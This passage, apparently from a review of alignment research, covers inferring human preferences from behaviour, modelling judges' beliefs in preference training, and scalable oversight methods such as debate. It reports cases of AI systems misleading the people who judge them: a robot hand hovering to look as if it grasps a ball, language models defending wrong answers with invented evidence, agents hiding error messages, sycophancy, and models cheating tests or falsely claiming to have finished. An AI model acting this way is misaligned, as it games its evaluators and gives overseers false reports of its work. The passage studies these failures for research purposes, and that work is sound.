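Telling Alice about the unlocked buildings would help, just as telling the commuter about the bridge would, but the observer has to know which fact she is missing. If she was told and then walked through one of the buildings to the bakery, even the observer who had been 95% sure she wanted fast food would fall back to 50:50.

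### Estimating beliefs and wants together

Rane and colleagues generalize the second observer's approach. Their model estimates a person's reward function and construal (the simplified version of the situation that the person plans with) together. In step 3, it calculates how likely the person's choices would be if they were planning with that construal.

They also give a formula for how much could go wrong without this. It compares how well a system would perform after estimating construals with how well it would perform after assuming that people see the situation accurately:

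difference in performance ≤ γ × largest reward × mismatch ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The mismatch, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the largest gap, across all situations and actions, between what would happen and what the person expects. The possible damage grows with the mismatch, and grows very fast as γ approaches 1, when distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

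The formula gives only an upper limit, which is sometimes too high to be informative. For example, someone who takes an open door for a solid wall has a mismatch of 2 at that door. If γ is 0.9 and no reward is larger than 1, the formula gives a limit of 180, but no two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20 under those conditions. So the formula shows that ignoring people's construals could lead to much worse results, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

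To test whether the problem occurs in practice, the researchers built mazes that work like Alice's city. Each contains blue blocks that look like obstacles, but some have a lighter notch that a walker can pass through. Simulated walkers headed for a pink goal or a yellow one. Some understood the notches, while others treated every block as solid. The two preferences and two kinds of understanding combined to make four scenarios, each with three mazes.

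Both models did well when the walker understood the notches. Their results differed when she preferred the pink goal but didn't understand the notches, and so reached it in only one of the three mazes. The model that estimated only rewards wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that she preferred yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

The researchers then asked 100 people to judge the same walkers. In the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% identified the preferred goal, and in the hard case 70% did. Across the scenarios, people's judgements correlated more closely with the joint model's (0.970) than with the reward-only model's (0.757).

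Each correlation rests on only four data points, so the correlations are weaker evidence than they sound. The reward-only model's 0.757 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.242), and most of the contrast between the models comes from the single hard case. The instructions also told participants that walkers always choose their preferred colour if they think they can reach it, and that some walkers may not be paying attention to the notches. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use this explanation once they have heard it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

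The joint model had the same kind of help, because the researchers wrote the possible construals into it by hand. They acknowledge that this would clearly not be enough in real settings, where there are countless features a person might overlook.

### Every reward fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data lets a machine work out how people plan without some further assumption. Collecting more data therefore can't by itself replace writing the possibilities by hand.

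They divide a person into two parts. One is her reward function, R. The other is a planner, p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases, false beliefs and forgetfulness. Her policy is the complete list of what she would do in every situation. Behaviour is then the result of applying the planner to the reward:

p(R) = policy

The observer knows only the policy and wants to recover R. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Alice's trips are therefore compatible with her loving pastry, hating it, or wanting something unrelated to it.

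Observing the person in more environments can't resolve the ambiguity about the planner, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. By contrast, some of the better-known ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes neither the best behaviour nor the order of the person's preferences. Others disappear if the observer watches a perfectly rational person in enough different environments.

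A wrong guess could have very bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, show that whatever a machine does in this state of ignorance, there is some possible reward function under which its choice is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually deal with it by preferring simple ones. Nobody would seriously propose that Alice wants to be struck by lightning but has a planner that sends her to the bakery. So perhaps a machine that looked for the simplest planner and reward would find the sensible pair.

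Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would probably find one of three absurd pairs instead:

- **Alice wants nothing.** Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- **Alice wants exactly what she does.** Her reward function gives 1 point to whatever action she in fact takes and 0 to every other. Her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so she never makes a mistake.
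- **Alice wants the opposite of what she does.** Her reward function takes away a point for every action she in fact takes, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward, so she is wrong every time.

All three pairs predict Alice's behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward in any correct pair reproduces Alice's policy, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd pair consists of the policy plus a line or two of code, so the absurd pairs are about as simple as a correct pair can be.

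A sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to reproduce her behaviour and also record which parts are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers (the last digits of people's social security numbers, in one experiment) change what people will pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But their claim that sensible pairs are more complex is a conjecture, which they support with examples like this one but don't prove. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is very short.

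Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. Suppose a machine has found the sensible pair. If we reverse the sign of every reward and also make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward function it receives, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore gives the machine almost no reason to choose what Alice wants over its exact opposite. A machine that chose the opposite would still predict her behaviour perfectly, but it would work against her if it tried to help.

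Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this didn't rule out the absurd pairs. They also considered requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which rules out the three pairs above but not others that split the complexity between the two parts.

### What observation leaves out

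Anyone who infers wants from behaviour therefore has to assume something about how people plan or what they are likely to want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

We can't get such an assumption from observation, or from psychology that only describes what people do, because a person's policy already includes how she would behave in every laboratory and answer every questionnaire. A psychologist can establish that Alice walked past an unlocked door on the way to the fast-food shop, but calling this an oversight also requires a view about what she was trying to achieve.

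People take such views all the time, and often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In other research they cite, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. An engineer who builds in a human standard of rationality therefore has to choose whose standard to use.

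A science of how people think, as well as what they do, might reveal more about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who stays in against a confident opponent. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that his cards are better. Her move is the same in both cases but her reasoning is different, so someone who could follow the reasoning could tell what she wanted. However, they would first have to know which part of the reasoning represented her estimate of her chance of winning, and that also requires interpretation.

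### Learning the biases from data

The theorem leaves open how much has to be assumed. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to assume as little as possible. They had in mind cases like a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. If a system assumed that she overvalues short-term pleasures, it might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

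They trained a neural network to act as the planner and then worked backwards through it to find the reward function. The demonstrators were simulated people moving around a grid. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. The researchers measured success by how much of the available reward a system could earn by pursuing the goals it had inferred.

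Both versions of the method assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. One was also given the true reward for some tasks, and it earned 89.5% of the available reward on average. The other was given no true rewards but started from the assumption that demonstrators are close to rational, and it earned 86.4%. Networks trained to treat every demonstrator as noisily rational earned 79.7%, and those trained to treat every demonstrator as perfectly rational earned 67.0%.

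When the researchers removed the starting assumption of near-rationality, the score fell to 2.6%, but the network predicted behaviour better. In new grids, it predicted 72% of a perfectly rational demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% with the assumption. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which allows a system to predict a person well without identifying what she wants.

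Learned planners also did worse when the demonstrator was perfectly rational, earning about 87% of the available reward, compared with 98% for a conventional planning calculation. The conventional calculation did nearly as well with several biased demonstrators, but fell to about 9% with some of the noisy ones. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need a mixture of learning and built-in knowledge of human biases. Neural networks have improved enormously since 2019, so learned planners may well do better now, but they still need a starting assumption.

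### How accurate the assumption has to be

If we can't avoid using some model of human planning, we need to know how good it has to be. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias and compared what an observer could learn from each. Treating a biased person as noisily rational was often disastrous. It could leave the observer with a worse idea of what she wanted than if the observer had ignored her behaviour and kept the original guess.

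But a biased person could reveal more than a rational one if the observer understood the bias. In a driving example, a driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether she likes to go fast or slowly, so an observer can't learn which speed she prefers by watching her. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about her preferences, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none.

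The model didn't have to be exact, either. In many cases, it was enough to get the type of bias right, even if its strength was wrong. Observers who knew that a person was short-sighted, but modeled it with the wrong mathematics, still did much better than those who assumed she was noisily rational.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a guarantee that better models of people lead to better estimates of what they want. They first found that when actions vary continuously, as in turning a steering wheel, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour and still produce an enormous error in the estimated reward. Their proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer recorded. Real people are unlikely to depart from a model in this way.

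Their second result excludes such cases by assuming that choices respond smoothly to rewards. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead her to choose vanilla. Under this assumption, the error has a limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the model of the person

The number c is larger when choices respond more sharply to rewards. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

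They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer that assumed they played almost perfectly would be wrong about where they were trying to land. The observer's estimate of the target steadily improved as the researchers blended its model of the players with an imitation of their real behaviour.

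This is encouraging, but blending in the right answer guarantees that each new model is closer to the truth. A new theory from psychology might be more accurate on average but less accurate about the choices that matter most. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a single true reward function, so their guarantee applies only after someone has dealt with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

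Chan and colleagues found that assuming a very short-sighted person is rational, which is a large error, makes inferences about what that person wants much less accurate. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that small errors usually have little effect. Neither study suggests that an observer needs a complete theory of human planning, although nearly all their evidence comes from simulations.

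### Blind spots and changing tastes

Recent work deals with people who are harder to model. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, researchers reversed the usual problem by taking a driver's goals as known and trying to infer what she habitually overlooks. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may watch for ice by default, while someone from southern California may not.

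Researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention and recorded 125 trips by each. Their method for inferring these habits from the trips was more accurate for a habit of ignoring traffic cones, which carried a small penalty if hit, than for a habit of ignoring parked cars, which carried a penalty ten times as large. The simulated drivers paid attention to whatever mattered most to their plans, so the danger of hitting a parked car usually overrode the habit of ignoring it, and the habit seldom showed in their driving. If real people are similar, a system could watch someone for a long time without discovering their most dangerous habit of inattention.

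The method also assumes that a driver decides at the start of a trip what to pay attention to and never changes it, but the experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that people add details as they go.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries different genres of film before discovering that she prefers thrillers. It proves that what an observer can infer about her preferences depends on what the observer assumes about how she learns.

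Suppose the observer assumes only that the viewer's choices improve, so that on average she loses less and less by not choosing the best option. The observer can then learn her favourite by predicting that she will like whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she likes the other options. She would end up watching thrillers whether comedies were a close second or she hated them.

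Now suppose the observer assumes that she is noisily rational and that her own estimates of what she likes become accurate over time. Then even her occasional choices are evidence of how much she likes each genre. If she settles into watching thrillers three times as often as comedies, the observer can calculate how much more she enjoys them, provided it knows how noisy her choices are. The weaker assumption is enough for a film service to recommend her favourite genre, but this stronger one also lets it judge what to offer when there are no thrillers left. The observer can't tell from her viewing record alone which assumption is right.

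### Which claim survives

These findings count against the strong claim that alignment must wait for a scientific theory of how people model the world. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that machines can't work out what people want from data alone, because the data contain no standard for telling a mistake from a preference. The theorem doesn't support the strong claim, since a theory of how people in fact think would not contain that standard either. Assumptions much cruder than a scientific theory, for example that a person is fairly competent or somewhat short-sighted, were also enough to get useful results.

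A defender of the strong claim could reply that all of these experiments took place in small artificial worlds, where the researchers knew what could go wrong. This is a fair reason not to trust the methods with anything important. It is a weaker reason to wait for a complete theory, since nobody has shown that one would do better than a rough model combined with a willingness to ask people.

The middle claim, that an aligned system must contain an explicit model of people's beliefs and concepts, has more support. When Alice doesn't know about a shortcut, a system has to separate what she believes from what she wants. Rane and colleagues' explicit model did this, while the reward-only model, which left beliefs out entirely, failed. But testing the middle claim requires comparing an explicit model with a system that has learned about people from large amounts of data, and none of these studies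 did that. Shah and colleagues' planner also learned most of its model of the demonstrator for itself.

The weak claim still holds, at least for systems that infer goals from behaviour. Such a system must account for people's beliefs somehow, but the theorem shows that somebody must also supply an assumption about what counts as a mistake, which the weak claim leaves out. Designers can write this assumption down as a model of the person or build it into the starting point of training, as Shah and colleagues did. An advantage of a written model is that other people can read it and object to it.

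## Interpreting people's judgements of AI work

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched video clips of its attempts and said which ones looked better. The hand ended up hovering between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, and people preferred those clips because they thought it was.

Like the commuter who thought the bridge was closed, the judges acted sensibly on a false belief. The commuter's navigation app played no part in her belief, but the judges' belief came from the behaviour they were judging, and rewarding that behaviour produced more of it.

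### How preference training works

The robot hand went through an early form of preference training. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method as a repeating cycle:

1. The system acts, at first randomly, and a person sees two short clips of what it did.
2. The person picks the clip that comes closer to the goal.
3. A program finds the reward function that best explains the person's choices so far.
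4. The system practises earning a high score from that reward function, and the program asks about new pairs of clips, choosing those it is least sure about.

Training on people's choices can teach a system things that are easy to recognise but hard to define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues report teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 choices between clips, which took a person less than an hour. They also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, and got a less elegant flip. People had to judge less than 1% of what their systems did. Developers now use this method to train language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips.

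Step 3 usually relies on a version of the noisy rationality assumption from inverse reinforcement learning:

P(judge prefers clip A to clip B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

If clip A is worth 2 points more than clip B, the formula predicts that the judge will prefer clip A about 88% of the time. It treats careless choices as random slips, so it can't represent a judge who consistently prefers clip A because she is wrong about what happened in it.

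Such mistakes can distort training in two directions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the example of an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer while the judge sees only a log of the results. If the agent hides its error messages, the judge may think a failed task succeeded and rate it too highly, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. A suspicious judge, by contrast, may doubt a short log even when the task went well, so the agent earns better ratings by filling the log with details she would rather not read. The paper calls this overjustification. Telling judges to be more sceptical could therefore replace the first distortion with the second.

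### Crediting the behaviour the judge believed she saw

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose keeping the judge's feedback but interpreting it as a response to what she believed the AI did. If the system knows the judge thought the hovering hand was holding the ball, it can conclude from her praise that she likes grasping, without taking the praise as evidence that she likes hovering.

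They describe each behaviour by its features, meaning the properties of it that matter to the person. The person likes or dislikes each feature to some degree, which gives the feature a weight. Two sums then use the same weights:

true value = sum of (how far each feature is present × its weight)

feedback = sum of (how far the judge believes each feature is present × its weight)

Suppose a judge gives a weight of 2 to the hand grasping the ball and a weight of −1 to it making a mess. The system has her feedback on two clips and her beliefs about each, but not these weights. In the table, (1, 0) means a grasp and no mess.

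| What happened | What the judge believes | Feedback | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand hovers in front of the ball (0, 0) | A clean grasp (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| The hand grasps the ball and knocks over a cup (1, 1) | The same (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary preference training would give hovering a higher score than a real but messy grasp. A system with a model of the judge's beliefs can instead work out the weight she gives each outcome. The first clip shows that grasping is worth 2 points. The second shows that a grasp with a mess is worth 1, so the mess must be worth −1. The system then gives hovering a score of 0, even though the judge gave it her highest mark.

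### How much the judge has to notice

Now suppose the judge believes that every clip shows both a grasp and a mess, and gives each clip 1 point. The system learns only that the two weights add up to 1. Weights of 2 and −1 fit her feedback, but so do weights of 0 and 1, which would reward the hand for knocking over cups and ignoring the ball.

Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves undetermined the ambiguity. There is ambiguity if some change to the weights would leave all the feedback the same but alter the value of something the system could do. Here, adding a point to one weight and subtracting a point from the other is such a change. A belief model is complete when no such change exists, and the feedback then determines the value of everything the system could do.

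A model can be complete even if the judge hasn't seen every possible behaviour. In the first example, she never saw a mess without a grasp, but its features, (0, 1), are those of a grasp with a mess, (1, 1), minus those of a grasp alone, (1, 0). Its value must therefore be 1 − 2, or −1. The system can work out the value of any behaviour this way if it can get that behaviour's features by adding and subtracting combinations the judge has at some point believed she was seeing.

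The judge doesn't have to be right every time, either. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a judge reviews four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because she never thinks she is looking at a flaw, the system can't tell from her feedback how much she dislikes flaws, or even whether she does. A system that concluded that she likes them would write insecure code on purpose. But if she spots a flaw in a fifth piece of code, the system can tell from her reaction how much she dislikes flaws. This works even if she never notices the first flaw, as long as the system knows that she missed it.

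A person judging an AI's work has to recognise each kind of flaw at least sometimes. Designers could help by pointing out an example and asking what she thinks of it, which is much easier than teaching her to find every flaw herself.

### A stand-in for the judge's beliefs

So far, the system has had an exact account of which features the judge uses and what she believes about each clip. Lang and Forré don't think this is realistic, since nobody has a list of the features people use. They also point out that a belief model can be correct but useless. A model with "goodness" as its only feature always fits, but its designers would already need to know the person's values to say how much goodness a behaviour contains.

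They therefore relax the requirement with what they call belief model covering. A stand-in model covers the judge's real one if, for any weights she might have, some set of weights in the stand-in gives the same true values and the same feedback. If the stand-in is also complete, any weights in it that reproduce the judge's feedback will give the true values, so nobody needs to discover how she thinks.

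For example, the judge might think of mess as the number of things knocked over, while the stand-in has separate counts for cups and plates. Giving each count a weight of −1 reproduces her dislike of mess, so the stand-in covers her model. But its extra detail can create new ambiguity. If every messy clip shows one cup and one plate falling, we can't tell from her judgements whether she minds both or only the cups.

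Assuming that cups and plates count equally would solve this. Lang and Forré analyse a similar case, in which a judge with a partial view watches a hand press a button on a small grid. Her feedback is ambiguous until they assume that she doesn't care which way round the scene is. A modest assumption about people can be enough to resolve the ambiguity, but someone has to know that it is true.

For realistic tasks, they suggest building the stand-in from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Its internal representations would serve as the features, on the assumption that human concepts translate into them in a simple way. The method has four steps:

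1. One copy of the model reads the full record of what the system did.
2. Another copy represents what the judge believes the system did.
3. Designers find weights for the second copy's features that predict the judge's feedback.
4. They apply those weights to the first copy's features and train the system on the resulting scores.

Step 2 is the most speculative. If the judge only lacks information, as when a camera doesn't show how far away a ball is, designers can show the second copy exactly what she saw. But if she sees everything and misunderstands it, the second copy has to misunderstand it too. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. Neither is sure to work, because a model can imitate a person's answers while still representing the truth internally, and an earlier version could have quite different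 blind spots from a person's.

The paper is entirely theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested the full method experimentally since. Its main results assume that judges give exact scores, whereas in preference training they usually choose between two outputs. Lang and Forré acknowledge that their guarantee fails for typical foundation models when the feedback consists of choices, and that only experiments can show how much this matters.

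### Answers that convince without being correct

The robot hand could have been a quirk of one camera. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same failure in language models, under ordinary training conditions. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.)

The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a passage several thousand words long, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The judges, 35 experienced readers, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers knew the correct verdicts, so they could compare the judges'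 accuracy before and after the models' preference training.

They trained one version of the question-answering model on judgements of similar answers and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but the judges' approval rose and their accuracy fell.

| What the model trained on | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong outputs judged correct |
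|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Simple tests of programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | Up by 18.3 points |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, since there were only two answers to choose from. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed every test the judges thought of but failed on other inputs. The models did all this without being asked to. A detection method that had almost perfectly identified deliberately planted flaws in another model did no better than chance here.

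This is strong evidence that preference training can reward false beliefs about the work. The size of the effect in other settings is less clear. The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters, and the judges were in a hurry. The programming model also trained against a simulated judge, which approved any program that passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because judges in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple. The simulated verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of real judges, close to the 0.63 correlation between real judges.

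### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, looks like another case of people rewarding the wrong thing. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual evidence, which is that in a widely used collection of human preferences, whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it.

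But this preference has two possible explanations. A person who wrongly believes a medicine is safe may approve of an answer that says so because she likes being agreed with, or because she wants accuracy and thinks she is getting it. Her feedback is the same in both cases, but a system that knew about her false belief would learn to correct her only in the second case.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that a liking for flattery doesn't fully explain which answers people prefer. Across three preference datasets, the answers people chose were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

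Human preferences may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Developers normally train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and then train it on preferences. After fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

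One test measured how often a model agreed with the user's stated opinions. The smallest model, SmolLM3, agreed 71% of the time before fine-tuning and 92% afterwards, and preference training left the figure unchanged. Another test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. All three models did this most often before any fine-tuning, when no training had yet rewarded them for pleasing people.

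The second result needs to be read with care because, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues, such tests don't separate how strongly an objection pushes a model from how confident the model was in its answer. A model that was barely confident might give up its answer under slight pressure without being especially inclined to agree. People could also have influenced the earlier stages indirectly, since they write or select many of the fine-tuning examples. Even so, sycophancy is weaker evidence that misread approval leads models astray than Wen and colleagues' experiment is. If Yang and colleagues are right, a perfect model of the judge's beliefs would leave most sycophancy in place, because most of it is present before the judging starts.

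### Improving the judgement instead

OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to see, so people could tell when the robot hand was only hovering. This solved the problem without modelling anyone's beliefs.

This is a simple example of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people can't fully evaluate alone. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) cognitive science agenda treats this as a problem of designing a judging process that rewards good work even though the judges know less than the model, have limited attention and make systematic mistakes. The agenda poses research questions and doesn't report results, but other studies give some idea of what to expect.

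**Confidence weighting** gives more influence to judgements that people are sure of, or to people whose confidence is usually justified. It helps only if confident judgements are more often right. Wen and colleagues found that, after training, judges were often confident that wrong outputs were correct, so weighting could have made the training signal worse. (Their payment scheme discouraged judges from saying they were unsure, which makes the confidence ratings hard to interpret.)

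**Pooling** combines the verdicts of several people. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of eleven about 75%. But if each judge is wrong 58.5% of the time, as in the worst of Wen and colleagues' results, a majority of eleven is right only about 28% of the time. Pooling also helps little when judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred people watching the robot hand through the same camera would not have done much better than one.

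In **deliberation**, judges discuss their preferences before rating. UK AISI says this can have an outsized effect on a group's accuracy. Giving judges more time to think might also help, but would produce fewer judgements to train on. The agenda suggests that judges should ideally decide quickly on both very easy and very hard cases, and asks whether they do.

In **assisted rating**, other AI systems help the judge. Lang and Forré cite a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues in which criticisms written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would have missed alone. UK AISI is concerned that people may ignore good advice out of overconfidence or follow bad advice without question.

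**Debate** is meant to help a judge who can't tell whether an AI adviser is trustworthy. Two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and a person decides which answer is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one.

Human trials of debate have produced mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short arguments for both sides did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) held longer exchanges between human debaters, whose judges saw only the arguments and selected quotations from the text. These judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the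 time, compared with 60% for people who had no such help.

These are substantial improvements, but the debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the text, which isn't possible in other tasks. The UK AISI agenda describes earlier trials at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by building long arguments with hard-to-find flaws. Researchers responded to the first tactic with a form of cross-examination and have proposed a new kind of debate to deal with the second. According to the agenda, nobody has yet tested this proposal experimentally.

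### Work that people judge badly

Better judging may not be enough for the research that developers most want AI agents to do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium once thought to carry light waves. Most physicists accepted it without evidence throughout the 19th century, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds.

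Developers may not get a second chance if they wrongly conclude that a powerful AI agent is safe to deploy, whereas physicists could be wrong for decades and still correct their mistakes. The paper argues that training on human approval makes such errors harder to find, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. It reports that current models often fail in ways that are still fairly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

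According to the paper, careful selection of judges, clearer interfaces and structured deliberation will probably not be enough for these tasks. Debate and similar methods divide a hard question into easier ones, but someone still has to combine the answers. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability that an agent is secretly working against its developers, then reads ten studies that each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on the same assumption, and so count as one, it falls only to about 33%. The reviewer could understand every study correctly and still reach a badly wrong conclusion if she wrongly assumed they were independent.

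Belief modelling might help in principle, because a system that knew the reviewer had overlooked the shared assumption could discount her approval. But the system would itself have to recognise the assumption, and people would have to be able to recognise such problems at least sometimes. According to the paper, some future alignment research will probably rely on arguments that no human can follow. If people never recognise a flaw in such an argument, even after someone points it out, their feedback contains no information about how bad it is.

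### How much each remedy needs to know

Lang and Forré observe that the main alternatives to their method don't explicitly model people. But each alternative still depends on some facts about what judges believe or how they make mistakes.

| Remedy | What designers need to know about judges | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | Nothing, because it assumes judges know what happened | Judges are wrong about the work |
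| Asking only about work that people understand | Which work they understand | What the system learns doesn't carry over to harder work |
| Giving judges a better view | What information they are missing | They have the information but misinterpret it |
| Confidence weighting and pooling | Whether confidence goes with accuracy, and whether judges share the same errors | Most judges are confidently wrong in the same way |
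| Assisted rating and debate | Which arguments people can assess, and when they trust advice too much or too little | A false argument is too hard to refute |
| Belief modelling with a covering model | What judges believe about each piece of work, in terms that translate into their own | The model doesn't share their mistakes, or they never recognise some kind of flaw |

None of these remedies needs a general theory of how people model the world, which counts against the strong claim. Designers can learn most of what the remedies do need by giving judges work of known quality and recording where they misjudge it. For difficult research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests having non-experts judge tasks that experts can check.

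Lang and Forré offer a precise mathematical proposal, but no experimental support, for the middle claim, that an aligned system must contain an explicit model of people's beliefs. Debate has at least improved people's accuracy in trials. When designers can find out what judges are missing, showing it to them, as OpenAI did with the white lines, is simpler than modelling their beliefs. A belief model would be most useful where designers can predict a mistake but can't prevent it, such as when there is too much code for anyone to check carefully. Judges could then examine a small sample, with as much help as they need, to show how much they dislike each kind of flaw, and the model could correct for what they miss in the rest.

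## Translating between human and machine concepts

Lang and Forré's method for correcting mistaken approval assumes that people's concepts translate simply into the features inside a large AI model. That might not be true, because the model may represent the world quite differently from the way people do.

Suppose a commuter asks her navigation app for a quiet road. The app stores the speed and number of cars on every stretch at every hour, but it has no entry for "quiet". If it substitutes "few cars", it might send her down an empty lane beside a noisy motorway. To do what she asked, it has to find which combination of the things it represents matches what she means. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or machine uses to describe the world, and researchers call the task of matching two ontologies "ontology identification".

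### Shared words and unshared concepts

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues use an example to show why shared concepts have to come before shared values. A young child watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, narrow one, and believes the tall glass has more juice. The child and the adult may both want equal shares but disagree about whether the shares are equal.

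Their examples from AI include an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. It used the word correctly as long as wolves and snow appeared together, so its mistake would show only on a picture with one but not the other.

Rane and colleagues trace the difficulty to an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and nothing the speaker does will show which is right. So even if a chatbot uses a word fluently, it may not mean what people mean by it.

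Quine's argument also applies to people, though, and they mostly understand each other. Rane and colleagues reply that people have similar bodies and experiences, so someone can assume more about what a friend means by "apple" than about what a machine means. This is reasonable, but it makes the problem a matter of degree, and only measurement can show how much worse it is with machines.

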